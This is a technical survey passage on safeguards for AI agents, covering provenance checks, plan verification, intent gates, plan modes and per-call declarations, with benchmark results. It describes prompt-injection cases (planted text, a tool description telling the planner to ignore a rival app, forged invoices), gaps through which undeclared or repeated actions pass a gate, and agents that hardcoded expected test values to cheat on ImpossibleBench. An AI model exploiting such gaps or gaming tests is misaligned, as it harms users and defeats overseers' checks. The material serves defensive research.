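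If the user has never paid the plumber, someone has to vouch for the account number. Girrens and Wang suggest scoped endorsement, which raises the trust level of a value after an explicit check. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose sorting actions by risk. Reading a calendar would need only a basic provenance check, and moving a file to a shared folder would need a light confirmation if any argument was untrusted. A wire transfer would keep the full check and also need multi-factor approval. They warn that people who get too many confirmation requests start approving them without reading. A user with no record of the plumber's account can't tell a forged number from a real one, so confirmation helps only if the user checks the number another way, such as by phoning the plumber.

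Conditions cause a less obvious difficulty. SPA is a system like CaMeL in which the planner writes a complete plan in a small special-purpose language and a checker tests it before a deterministic interpreter runs it. Its rule for trust, with the levels in a single ranking, amounts to this:

trust(step) = the lowest trust among the step's arguments and the conditions that decide whether it runs

A tool call passes only if trust(step) is at least the level the tool requires. Suppose the program takes the account from the saved payees and the amount from the user, but makes the transfer only `if invoice.amount <= 400`. That condition depends on an email, so the checker would reject the plan because of the plan's safety cap. The rule exists because anyone who controls the condition controls whether the payment happens, but here it would give the planner a reason to drop a sensible precaution.

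The program sends Dana a fixed sentence. If it also sent her the amount, the message would contain data from an email. A confidentiality policy could then refuse the message if the readers record did not list her as a reader of that email.

### What the provenance checks cost

Girrens and Wang measured how these checks affected performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office tasks involving email and files, Slack, travel and banking. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, to plan and to read outside text. In 949 further runs, they planted malicious text in the tool results.

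| SPA configuration | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, no flow checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed plan, flow checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |

Fixing the plan alone stopped nearly every attack. The four that got through all targeted the same banking task. The flow checks stopped those four but cut the share of completed tasks by almost half. About 81% of runs reached execution without the checks, and about 37% did with them. The checker rejected the plan in 53% of runs, usually because the plan passed an untrusted tool's output to a tool that required trusted input, as in paying an invoice from an email.

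The test probably understates the value of the checks, which don't seem worth using on these figures. The planted text consists mostly of instructions, and a fixed plan already prevents those from adding calls. Flow checks are meant for cases like an invoice that has a forged account number but contains no instruction, and the attack in this experiment seldom resembles that.

Storing data between requests weakens the protection of planning before reading. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks the agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If Tuesday's planner reads the stored details, it also reads anything an attacker put in them. SPA therefore shows the planner only a description of each stored item, such as its format and why the agent saved it. The stored value is available only while the plan is running, and it keeps its original trust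 label.

To test this, the researchers split each AgentDojo task into several requests. When an earlier step had stored the necessary item, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without flow checks and 89.9% with them. Letting the planner read the stored values raised task completion from 62.5% to 65.9% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.6%. Hiding the values therefore reduces task completion only slightly. The researchers did not try attacks designed for stored data on either configuration, so the difference in security remains largely untested.

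### Planning without seeing the tools

A planner that has read no emails may still have read text written by an attacker, because agents often use third-party tools and the planner reads each tool's description when choosing among them. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues exploited this in an existing system, IsolateGPT. They installed two apps that calculate taxi fares and wrote in one app's description that the planner should use it and ignore the other. When the user asked for both fares, the system returned only one.

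ACE divides planning into two stages. In the first, the planner reads only the user's request and a trusted summary of what the agent can do. It invents the tools the task would need, giving each a name, a description and declared input and output types, and then writes an abstract plan, which is a program that uses those tools. For the invoice, it might invent a `MailSearcher` and a `PaymentSender`.

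ACE then looks for installed apps that can replace the invented ones. It discards apps whose descriptions are too dissimilar and asks a language model, separately for each remaining pair of invented and installed apps, whether the installed app can do the job. One app's description therefore cannot bias the model against another app. The model also writes a small adapter where the inputs or outputs differ. Replacing the invented apps with the installed ones turns the abstract plan into a concrete plan.

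Before running the concrete plan, ACE analyses where information could flow. The user labels the request by sensitivity, and each app has a clearance. In one example, the plan loads the user's bank details with an app cleared for financial data and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data, so ACE rejects it. The analysis also catches leaks that can't be seen in any single line. One sample program sends a variable over the network at the start of each pass through a loop and loads the bank details into that variable at the end, so the first pass sends an empty string and the second sends the bank details. ACE finds this leak by repeating its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing.

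The labels in these examples concern secrecy, so they would not prevent a payment to a forged account. The declared types give some protection against planted text. When the malicious taxi app returned an instruction to misreport its rival's fare, ACE reported a type error for that app and the correct fare for the rival.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 planted-text attacks, ACE never ran an app the attacker wanted it to run. It used the app the user's request called for in 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the models. The benchmark's apps are dummies, so this measures whether ACE picked the right app, not whether it finished the work. On tasks that test whether an agent can combine tools correctly, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got at least 80% of the final answers right. An average request took 11 to 21 seconds with those two models and cost between 1 and 55 cents. The highest costs came with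 26 installed tools, because ACE may have to compare every invented tool with every installed one.

SPA has an optional mode built on the same idea, but it worked badly. On AgentDojo, about three quarters of runs ended because the software could not match an invented tool to an installed one, and only 14.1% of tasks succeeded even without flow checks. The model was smaller and the tools more varied than in ACE's tests. A planner that does not know which tools exist has to guess them, and it seems to guess well only when the tools are of a familiar kind.

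ACE's plans are written in a subset of Python. Because Python's behaviour is complicated, Li and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that ACE's analysis catches every leak.

### Testing the program before it runs

CaMeL checks each call when the interpreter reaches it. If the last step of a long program breaks a policy, the agent has already run all the earlier steps and may have made changes that are hard to undo. The whole program exists before it runs, so software can look for policy violations in advance. Dantas and colleagues list four ways to verify a plan: model checking, static analysis, theorem proving and the judgement of another language model. ACE's flow analysis is static. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses model checking, which explores all the states that a simplified model of the program can reach.

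CaMeLoT first parses the program into a state machine. Each tool call becomes a state, an `if` becomes a fork, and a loop becomes a choice between repeating and exiting. CaMeLoT labels each state with facts such as which tool is called there, which tools have already been called, and whether each argument is tainted, meaning that CaMeLoT can't establish that its source is trusted. Anything computed from a tainted value is also tainted.

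The rules are formulas in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about all the possible futures of a system. AG p means that p holds in every state on every path, and AF p means that every path eventually reaches a state where p holds. Three rules for the invoice could be:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never pay an account from an untrusted source | AG(call_transfer ⇒ ¬account_tainted) |
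| Tell Dana only after the payment | AG(call_send_email ⇒ transfer_called) |
| After the payment, always tell Dana | AG(call_transfer ⇒ AF call_send_email) |

The invoice program breaks the first rule and satisfies the other two. If the planner had placed the `send_email` line after the `if` block instead of inside it, the program would skip the transfer when the amount is too high but still tell Dana that the bill is paid. The model checker, nuXmv, would find this path and return it as a counterexample. CaMeLoT puts the counterexample into plain language and asks the privileged model to rewrite the program, up to a fixed number of times. None of this requires a tool call or any outside data.

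A gate cannot enforce the third rule, because it can only block calls, not add missing ones, but a model checker can check the whole program against the rule. If the program passes, Dana hears about every payment unless the program stops partway, for example because the email server fails or a CaMeL policy refuses the message.

CaMeLoT ignores the conditions and treats both branches of every `if` as possible. This keeps the state machine small but produces false alarms. Suppose the program had two blocks that both began `if invoice.amount <= 400`, one for the transfer and one for the email. No real run could enter the email block without entering the transfer block, but the checker would still include that path and reject a correct program.

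Nikolaou and colleagues rewrote CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as formulas and could fully express 22 of them. The other six depend on facts that exist only while the program runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. The formulas do not track who may read each value, so CaMeL's interpreter still performs those checks.

They then ran both systems on the 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacker. They switched off plan repair, except to replace operations that CaMeLoT does not support.

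| Outcome | All 97 tasks | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both complete the task | 42 | 22 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Only CaMeLoT completes it | 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Only CaMeL completes it | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both block the plan | 17 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Both run a plan that fails | 22 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

These runs contained no planted attacks, so the 17 plans that both systems blocked were attempts at legitimate tasks. Over a third of the banking tasks ended this way. In the 22 failures, by contrast, the interpreter ran the program that the model had written, but the program did not do what the user wanted. Those runs called the same tools in the same order as their plans.

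CaMeL did not complete most of the nine tasks that only CaMeLoT completed because it checks facts known only at run time, such as who can read a file. CaMeLoT probably missed the seven that only CaMeL completed because it marks data as tainted when it cannot establish beforehand that the data is trusted. For instance, it marks a calendar entry as tainted because the program must open the entry to find out whether the user wrote it. Six of the seven tasks are in the workspace suite, where CaMeLoT could fully reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for only one of 14 functions that read data. In real use, CaMeLoT would run before CaMeL, and a plan would have to pass both. On these figures, about 42 tasks would be completed, compared with 49 for CaMeL alone, unless repair allowed some of the others to succeed.

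The main gain is in rules that cover a whole run. Nikolaou and colleagues tested such rules on an agent that responds to security alerts on a company's computers. A safe eight-step plan examines the alert, confirms which machine is affected, opens a ticket, gets approval, isolates the machine and closes the ticket. The team wrote seven faulty versions by hand, including one that isolated the machine without approval and one that opened a ticket and never resolved or escalated it. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, in which the plan blocked a network address taken from the quarantined model's output.

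The seven-to-one score shows that CaMeLoT can test rules about order and completion, and that checks on single calls miss violations of those rules. It does not show how the two systems compare on typical faults, because the researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, and their simplified CaMeL tracked only taint and refused tainted input for only two tools.

In a further experiment, the model wrote the plans itself from requests designed to produce bad ones. One request told the agent to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT caught the fault in all four tests, while the simplified CaMeL caught it in none. A plan that skips approval here follows the user's request but breaks the organisation's policy, so the check protects the organisation from its user.

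CaMeLoT can also test a plan against the user's request. A language model reads the request and picks requirements from ten fixed forms, such as "after a, b must eventually happen" or "only these side effects may occur". Ordinary code turns them into formulas. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required state-changing tools for 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. In 20 hand-built cases, the resulting formulas accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one. A faulty plan could still pass if a model misread an ambiguous request in the same way when writing the plan and when extracting the requirements. The hand-built cases do not test for that.

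*Agentproof* (2026) applies similar tests to workflows that developers write in frameworks such as LangGraph, and finishes in under a second on graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. Dead ends and missing human approval steps were common across 18 workflows, so the faults these checkers look for also occur in plans written by developers.

Writing the rules takes longer. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, needed a few hours for each of three benchmarks, even with a language model writing the first draft, and ended up with 24 to 41 formulas per benchmark. While auditing their results, they found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left others out. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules under CaMeL, because it uses a separate Python policy for every tool.

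### A verified plan that nothing enforces

SOTERIA shows how much of the benefit depends on the interpreter. Its planner writes a plan as a set of states, with conditions for moving between them. In one example, an airline agent's plan for cancelling a reservation looks up the booking, works out how long ago the customer made it, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The plan omits a check the airline requires, that the customer has not already taken any of the flights. SOTERIA translates the plan and the airline's rules into Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier, which rejects the plan before any tool runs. Unlike CaMeLoT, SOTERIA keeps track of the conditions, so within a branch it can use the fact that the booking is less than 24 hours old.

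The planner then gets the error and tries again, up to eight times. When it could assemble plans from a library of smaller ones that had already passed the verifier, 65 of 68 plans passed within the limit, compared with 38 of 60 without the library. If no version passes completely, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified plan.

By default, no interpreter runs the verified plan. A language model carries out the task and receives the plan as a worklist, which gets shorter as results come in. It remains free to choose any tool, so the plan is advisory, although software has checked it. A separate monitor tests each call against the airline's rules, and the researchers switched the parts on one at a time in 50 simulated customer-service tasks:

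| Configuration | Rule violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Tasks without a violation | Rule violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 74% | 27 | 54% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 80% | 24 | 56% |
| Verified plan, with library | 12 | 80% | 22 | 58% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Verification hardly changed what the agents did. With only 50 tasks, the small improvements could be due to chance. A proof about a plan applies to a run only if the agent follows the plan, and these agents could depart from their plans whether or not the plans had been verified. He and colleagues also describe a strict mode that limits the agent to moves the plan allows, but this comparison did not include it.

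The monitor necessarily brought violations to zero, because it enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count them. It also did not reduce task success. With the monitor, GPT-5.4-mini completed 60% of the tasks without a violation, up from 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash completed 62%, up from 38%. When the monitor blocked a call, the agent could still see in the worklist what else it could do.

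## Checking an agent's calls against what it declared

Unlike an interpreter, a gate lets the model choose each call, then compares the call with the agent's declared plan for the whole task or its declared purpose for that call. How much drift the gate catches depends on how specific the declaration is and which parts of it the gate compares.

### Matching a call with a plan

A declaration for the invoice that software can check might look like this:

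```
Approved at 10:00, expires at 10:10
A. search_inbox   sender = "Brook Plumbing"   up to 3 calls
B. transfer       amount <= 400               1 call, after A
C. send_email     recipient = Dana            1 call, after B
```

It has no step for extracting the amount, because a model in a loop reads the invoice itself. Each time the model proposes a call, the gate could run this procedure:

```
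check(call, declaration, now):
    if now > declaration.expires:   return "expired"

    steps = the declared steps that use call.tool
    if none:                        return "undeclared tool"

    keep the steps whose limits accept call.arguments
    if none:                        return "arguments not covered"

    keep the steps whose required earlier steps have succeeded
    if none:                        return "out of order"

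    keep the steps that have calls left
    if none:                        return "too many calls"

    use up one call of the first step that remains
    return "match"
```

If the model searches the inbox and pays 380 euros, both calls match, and the payment uses up step B. A second payment of 380 euros is rejected as "too many calls". A transfer of 3,800 euros fails because its arguments don't match, and an email to Dana before the payment fails because it is out of order. At 10:11 even a correct payment fails. This time limit is useful because the facts behind an approval can change. For example, someone else may have already paid the plumber.

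The gate has to count a transfer before it runs. Otherwise, two simultaneous calls could both pass when the plan allows only one more. If the bank rejects the payment, the gate can subtract the transfer from the count. If the bank never answers, the money may or may not have left the account, so the safe course is to keep the transfer counted and ask a person.

A call may also fit more than one step. Suppose the declaration allows one payment of up to 1,000 euros and another of up to 400. If the agent pays 380 euros and the gate counts this against the larger allowance, the gate will then refuse a payment of 900 euros, even though the declaration allows both. The procedure above is therefore stricter than the definition of a permitted run, which requires only that the calls so far could be the beginning of one. A gate can avoid this by tracking every possible assignment of calls to steps,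 or by requiring the agent to name the step with each call.

The account number is the weak point of this design. An interpreter copies the number from the invoice to the transfer, but a model in a loop writes it out, so the gate receives only a string of digits. The gate can require that the number appear in the result of an earlier call, which catches a number the model made up. It doesn't catch a number from a forged invoice or from a planted line that gives a "corrected" account number, because those numbers also appear in the result of reading the inbox.

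### Intents in Microsoft's toolkit

The Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft's software for controlling agents, includes a gate of this kind. Microsoft's *Tutorial 48* calls a declaration an "intent". An intent begins as "declared" and becomes "approved" when a person or program accepts it. It is "executing" while the agent works and ends as "completed", "violated" or "expired", after which its state cannot change.

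An intent lists planned actions, each with a name and optional limits on its parameters, and can have an expiry time. In the tutorial, a payment agent declares that it will read a balance and transfer up to 1,000, and the intent expires after five minutes. When the agent proposes an action outside the list, the toolkit responds in one of three ways.

| Setting | Does the unplanned action run? | What else happens | Suggested use |
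|---|---|---|---|
| `soft_block` (default) | Yes | The agent's trust score falls and an alert goes out | Monitoring in production |
| `hard_block` | No | | High-security environments |
| `re_declare` | No | The agent must file a new intent | Regulated workflows |

Despite its name, the default `soft_block` setting doesn't block undeclared calls. In the tutorial, a payment agent calls `delete_account`, which it never declared. The toolkit records the drift, takes 50 points off the agent's trust score and allows the deletion, so the plan is only advisory. This is a sensible way to measure how often an agent drifts before enforcing its plan, because it doesn't change what the agent does. But it doesn't protect against irreversible actions, whether they come from a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake.

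When the agent finishes, the toolkit produces a closing report. For the payment agent, it lists `read_balance` and `transfer_funds` as planned, `read_balance` and `delete_account` as executed, `delete_account` as unplanned, and `transfer_funds` as missed. The list of missed actions shows declared steps that never happened, which blocking cannot catch. However, the report gives the intent's final state as "completed" even though the agent deleted an account and never made the transfer, so anyone who counts completed intents as successes would include this one.

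The tutorial shows no check on the order of actions or on how many times each one runs. Suppose the invoice agent declares a search, a transfer of up to 400 euros and an email. It pays 380 euros, the bank's confirmation gets lost, and the agent pays 380 euros again. The second transfer uses a declared tool and stays under the limit, so the tutorial's checks would count it as planned. The closing report would list nothing as unplanned or missed, and a reader would see that the plumber had been paid twice only by noticing the repeated transfer among the executed actions. The checks would also let the agent tell Dana about the payment before making it. The tutorial never tries a transfer above the declared limit, so it demonstrates enforcement of tool names only.

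An agent that delegates work can give a sub-agent a narrower intent. This child intent may contain only actions from the parent's list, and Microsoft's software raises an error if it contains anything else. For the invoice, the main agent could give a sub-agent an intent containing only `send_email`, so that text planted in the sub-agent's material could not lead to a payment. Restricting which actions are allowed does not limit the total number of calls, though. If the parent declares one transfer and gives two sub-agents an intent that includes `transfer`, each can pay the plumber unless something counts calls across the parent and all its sub-agents.

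The toolkit evaluates its ordinary policies, then checks the intent, then runs the action. It checks the intent only when the call includes an intent identifier. To hold an agent to its plan, a developer must therefore choose `hard_block` or `re_declare` and also make sure that no call can reach the tools without an identifier.

### A ceiling in place of a plan

*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes its system as enforcing intent at execution, but it uses "intent" in a different sense, for a number that sets how drastic the agent's actions may be. The agent has no control over this number. The system's gate checks it and three other variables before every call, and each of the four has a different owner.

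| Variable | What it controls | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which tools the agent may use | The operator's policy |
| Intent | The highest impact allowed in this task | Whoever or whatever started the task |
| Impact | How drastic a call is: 0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for deleting | The tool's author |
| Clearance | Whether this user may act on this resource | An external server |

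A call runs only if all three of these conditions hold:

- tool ∈ scope
- impact(tool, arguments) ≤ min(intent, cap)
- clearance(tool, arguments, user) = allow

The cap is an optional limit the policy places on a particular tool. Impact depends on the arguments, so the same shell tool can have an impact of 0 when it lists files and 2 when it deletes them. If the clearance server does not respond, the call is blocked. In one example, a user at intent level 1 asks the agent to delete a temporary file. Deletion has an impact of 2, so the gate blocks it even though the user asked for it.

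Splitting control among four owners is meant to keep any one of them, especially the model, from authorizing a call alone. If planted text leads the planner to request a deletion, the planner still cannot raise the intent level. But none of the four variables contains the plan. If the invoice task runs at level 1 and the tool's author rates a transfer as a write, both payments of 380 euros pass, and so does an email to a stranger, unless the clearance server denies them. KAIJU limits the agent's authority, but a call can stay within that authority and still depart completely from the declared plan.

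In KAIJU, by contrast, the model writes a graph of tool calls, and ordinary software runs each call once the calls it depends on have finished. This makes the agent more likely to carry out the steps it planned. Guerin and Guerin asked a ReAct agent and KAIJU for the current distance from the Moon to the Sun in parsecs. The ReAct agent tried one web search, hit a rate limit and answered from memory, while KAIJU ran the two searches in its plan and calculated the answer from the results. During the run, further model calls can add steps, cancel steps or end the task early, and any added tool calls face the same four checks as the original ones.

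The experiments measured speed and the quality of answers. On ten complex queries, KAIJU's fastest mode took 9.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for a ReAct agent. On ten simple queries, it took 3.9 seconds and the ReAct agent took 3.6. Most of the difference comes from running calls in parallel, since the gate adds less than a millisecond. The researchers did not test the system against attacks, so their argument that planted text cannot get past the gate is based on the system's design.

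### Plan modes in coding tools

Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes a plan for the user to approve. According to the developers' documentation, this mode restricts the agent only until the user approves the plan. It does not bind the agent to the approved plan, though a user might reasonably expect it to.

In plan mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, while the harness blocks edits to the source code. Nothing enforces this block in terminal sessions where the user has made a mode without permission checks available. The user can edit the plan, approve it, or send the agent back to planning. Approval switches the session to another permission mode, normally manual approval of each edit or "auto mode".

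With manual approval, the user can compare each edit with the plan. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text. According to Anthropic, the classifier sees the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic doesn't list the approved plan separately, although the plan might reach the classifier inside one of those calls. Most edits never reach the classifier, because auto mode automatically approves changes to files in the working directory, apart from certain protected files. An agent with an approved plan to change one file can therefore change twenty others without any software comparing the edits with the plan.

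Users who want a limit to hold after approval have to state it separately. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can disappear if the harness drops that message to shorten a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode.

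Other tools work similarly. adk-fluent's *Plan mode* documents a library for building agents on Google's Agent Development Kit. The library's plan mode has three states: off, planning and executing. During planning, the library denies every tool that changes anything. The model itself ends this state by calling `exit_plan_mode` with the text of its plan. The ordinary permissions then return, and the library keeps the text but doesn't use it to check calls. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that explores the code and drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* instead describes two layers of safeguards in Codex, a sandbox that limits what commands can touch and an approval policy that decides when the agent must stop and ask.

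An approved plan in these tools is advisory, in the terms used here. Plan mode still lets the user catch a misunderstanding by reading one document before the agent changes any code. It also prevents edits while the agent is still exploring. It is a weak defence against instructions hidden in the project's files, because the agent reads those files before it writes the plan, and the user has to notice any hidden instruction that ends up in the plan.

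### Declaring the purpose of each call

A plan written at the start says little about why a particular command runs an hour later. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, give the example of a coding agent that has to make failing tests pass and runs this command:

```
sed -i '22 s/^/# /' test.py
```

An agent that comments out line 22 of a test file may be trying something out briefly or disabling a test it cannot pass, and the command looks the same either way. The EPISTEME harness therefore also requires each shell tool call to include a free-text reason of at least 20 characters and one of seven types.

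| Type | Declared purpose | What proves it false |
|---|---|---|
| `collect-info` | Look at something | Any file changes |
| `test-hypothesis` | Try something out to test a belief | Any file changes |
| `verify` | Rerun a known check on finished work | Any file changes |
| `setup` | Prepare the environment | |
| `change-state` | Make a lasting change that the task requires | |
| `revert` | Undo an earlier change | It touches a file that no `change-state` call had changed |
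| `cleanup` | Remove the agent's temporary files | It creates or modifies a file, or deletes one the agent did not create |

The harness rejects a call with a missing type or a reason that is too short. Otherwise it runs the command in a sandbox without network access, compares the workspace files before and after, and records the declaration and the observed changes in a journal that the agent cannot edit. If the agent declared the `sed` command as `test-hypothesis`, the recorded file change will contradict the declaration. This checks effects, the fourth of the five levels of say-do consistency.

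The journal also records two weaker kinds of finding. A warning marks a command that looks inconsistent with its declared type, such as a command containing `rm` that was declared read-only. The text of a command doesn't prove whether it changes files, since `rm` on a missing file changes nothing and a Python script can rewrite files without containing any obvious keyword. The other kind marks any change to a file the operator has protected, whatever the agent declared.

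EPISTEME can run as a monitor, which lets every well-formed call through, or as a guardrail, which also refuses commands that look like changes but are declared with a read-only type. The guardrail would stop the `sed` command if the agent declared it an experiment, and allow it if the agent declared it `change-state`. It therefore checks whether the declared type fits the command, but not whether the action is acceptable.

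The seven types are very broad. `change-state` covers every edit an agent could make, so an agent that always declared it would never contradict its declarations. The agents in the experiment instead declared 96.3% of their 3,714 shell commands read-only and made most of their edits with a separate file-editing tool. The harness assigns `change-state` to those edits and asks the model only for a reason. The model cannot misstate a type it did not choose, so the comparison of types with effects covers only shell commands.

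### Checking claims against the server's records

EPISTEME checks a declaration by observing what the command does, which is too late for a bank transfer. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, check the declaration before the call runs. With each call, the agent submits a structured claim that states the purpose, the tool, the applicable policy rules, the expected effect, the risk level, the agent's uncertainty, and whether untrusted material influenced the request. The server compares these fields with its own records of what the user asked for, what the tool does, and which sources the agent has read.

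For an amount of money, the rule is:

amount in the call ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount the user's request allows

If the user's request allows 400 euros, a call for 380 with a claim of 380 passes. A call for 3,800 with a claim of 380 fails the first inequality because the call exceeds the claim. A call for 3,800 with a claim of 3,800 fails the second because the agent accurately declared a call that the user did not allow. The check therefore ensures both that the call stays within the claim and that the claim stays within what the user allowed.

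The server allows the call, denies it or sends it for review. It denies the call if it finds a contradiction, or if the agent fails to mention an untrusted source that the server knows it has read. If the agent understates the risk or reports high uncertainty, the server sends the call for review, where it becomes a draft that cannot run. The server then combines this result with the ordinary authorisation checks and applies the strictest verdict, so an agent's claims can make its treatment stricter but never more lenient. Claiming to be certain does not help the agent, because the server does not treat low uncertainty as evidence.

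Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and their software gave the intended verdict in all of them, denying or sending for review all 96 serious contradictions. This shows that the program implements its rules. When language models wrote the claims, the verdict matched the expected one in only 152 of 224 attempts, which suggests that models often write claims differently from how the designers intended. The security gain is also uncertain, because in a test with 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, the existing controls on risky actions already kept all 12 from running immediately. The claim check changed those verdicts to outright denials.

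The system also depends on the server having a specification of what the user wants. If a user asks an agent to "deal with the plumbing invoice", a person or program has to turn that request into an amount and a recipient before the server can evaluate the inequality.

### A proposed internet standard

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a common format for declarations that accompany single actions. It is an individual's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Its header lists the standards track as its intended status, but it is not a standard. Version 05 is dated 30 June 2026 and expires on 30 December 2026.

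Before each action, the agent submits the action's name, its goal, its reasoning, a confidence between 0 and 1 and an opinion on whether a person should decide. The reasoning must be labelled with a type, such as following a rule, following an instruction, drawing an inference or retrying after a refusal. A separate enforcement component signs the declaration and stores it in a log before evaluating any policy. This prevents anyone from inventing a justification afterwards and lets an investigator see what the agent declared at the time.

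The draft also requires an automatic check that the agent did what it declared. The check compares two strings, the name of the declared action and the name of the action that ran. It ignores the amount of a transfer, the recipient and the stated goal, so an agent that declares a payment to a plumber and pays someone else still passes. The agent submits the declaration and the action in the same request, and the two names must be identical, so a mismatch probably has some cause other than the model changing its mind. Version 04 lists three causes: a software error, an agent compromised after the declaration, and a race between declaring and acting.

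In version 04, Sato required a mismatch to trigger a critical alert and halt the session until a person resolved it. Version 05 requires only a warning alert. Sato says the format records declared intent without verifying it, and notes under the heading "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof" that a compromised agent may describe its reasoning falsely.

Policies can use the declared fields, and in some of the draft's examples a declaration increases what an agent may do. One policy in version 04 permits a payment if the agent declares that it is following an instruction, and another lets it close a booking if it declares a confidence of at least 0.8. This gives an agent trying to finish its task a reason to declare these values even when they are inaccurate. Version 05 adds a warning for when an agent's confident requests are refused or escalated too often, and it forbids granting elevated privileges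 on declared confidence alone. Zhu and Wang's scheme avoids the problem because no claim can increase an agent's permissions.

### What a refused agent finds out

Designers also have to decide how much to tell the model when a call fails the check. More detail helps an agent correct an honest mistake, but it can also help a hijacked agent find a way around the check.

| System | What the model learns about a refusal |
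|---|---|
| KAIJU | That the step failed |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Usually the name of the rule that blocked the action |
| EPISTEME | What was wrong with the declaration, so that it can resubmit |
| Intent Declaration Primitive | The reason, the actions available instead, and which declared fields would have to change |

KAIJU hides the most from the model about why a call failed. Guerin and Guerin cite experiments in which attackers who adapted to what they saw got past twelve defences more than 90% of the time, and conclude that the model should not be able to tell a blocked call from a broken tool. Hiding the reason also affects the plan, because when a step fails, KAIJU asks a model for a replacement, which may be the same tool with other arguments or a different tool. If the model mistakes a forbidden transfer for a tool failure, it may propose another way to make the payment.

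Sato's draft warns against revealing policy thresholds, yet its example of helpful guidance states that the next attempt needs a confidence of "0.75 or above". The agent can meet this requirement by typing 0.75, so this kind of guidance improves the agreement between declaration and policy without changing the action.

If an agent's calls keep being refused, a person eventually has to step in. Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and the user then has to approve actions again. Sato's draft halts the session once an action reaches the policy's limit on refusals, and passes the history of attempts to a person.

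### Agents that admitted to cheating

Bobadilla and colleagues tested whether the declarations in EPISTEME expose misbehaviour, using ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. In half of the 206 tasks, one test expects a wrong value, and in the other half, two tests expect different values for the same input. A program that follows the specification cannot pass, so the right response is to report the faulty test. An agent that passes anyway has either tampered with the tests or written code that exploits them, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for one input.

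Two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, attempted every task. The harness ran as a monitor, so the declarations did not affect what the agents could do. Of the 412 runs, 400 finished, and 49 of those involved cheating.

| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Runs with cheating | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Cheating stated in the agent's own reasons | 14 | 30 | 44 |
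| Declared type contradicted by file changes | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The agents' stated reasons revealed the cheating in 44 of the 49 runs (90%). One agent wrote that it was putting in a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The mechanical comparison found a contradiction in three runs, where the agent had edited the test file with a shell command it had declared as read-only or as a revert. Those three agents had also disclosed the cheating in their reasons, so the comparison found no additional cases.

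In 33 of the 49 runs the agent wrote code that exploited the tests, always using the file-editing tool. The harness assigns that tool's type, so the comparison had no declaration from the model to check for these edits. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest requiring the model to declare a type for file edits too. That would catch an agent that called a lasting edit an experiment, but not one that wrote a lookup table and declared `change-state`, because that declaration would be true.

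Almost all the cheating agents said they would cheat and then did. The poker players behaved in much the same way, carrying out the decision they had just stated. Human readers caught the misconduct by comparing the agents' stated reasons with the user's task. A gate that checked only whether each call matched its own declaration would have let nearly all of these runs through.

The 90% figure also depends on readers knowing where to look. The researchers first used mechanical rules to identify the cheating runs, then located the calls that carried out the cheating. Two people judged whether the reasons for those calls disclosed it, and agreed on 46 of the 49 before discussion. Someone auditing the journals without that help would have to search 6,998 calls across 400 runs. The study does not report how often an innocent run contains a reason that looks like an admission. It also has no comparison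 group of agents that did not have to give reasons. The agents might have been as frank in their ordinary comments, and a lookup table of expected answers is visible in the code even without a stated reason.

Nothing in the experiment gave the agents a reason to hide anything. The system prompt contained only the instructions for using the harness, the declarations had no consequences, and the feedback after a failed attempt pushed the agents towards passing the tests. The result shows that these models usually give a frank reason when asked under such conditions. This is useful evidence that stated reasons can help find mistakes and careless shortcuts, where the agent has no stake in what the record contains, but it is weak evidence about an agent that is trying to conceal something because of its training or because planted text told it to.

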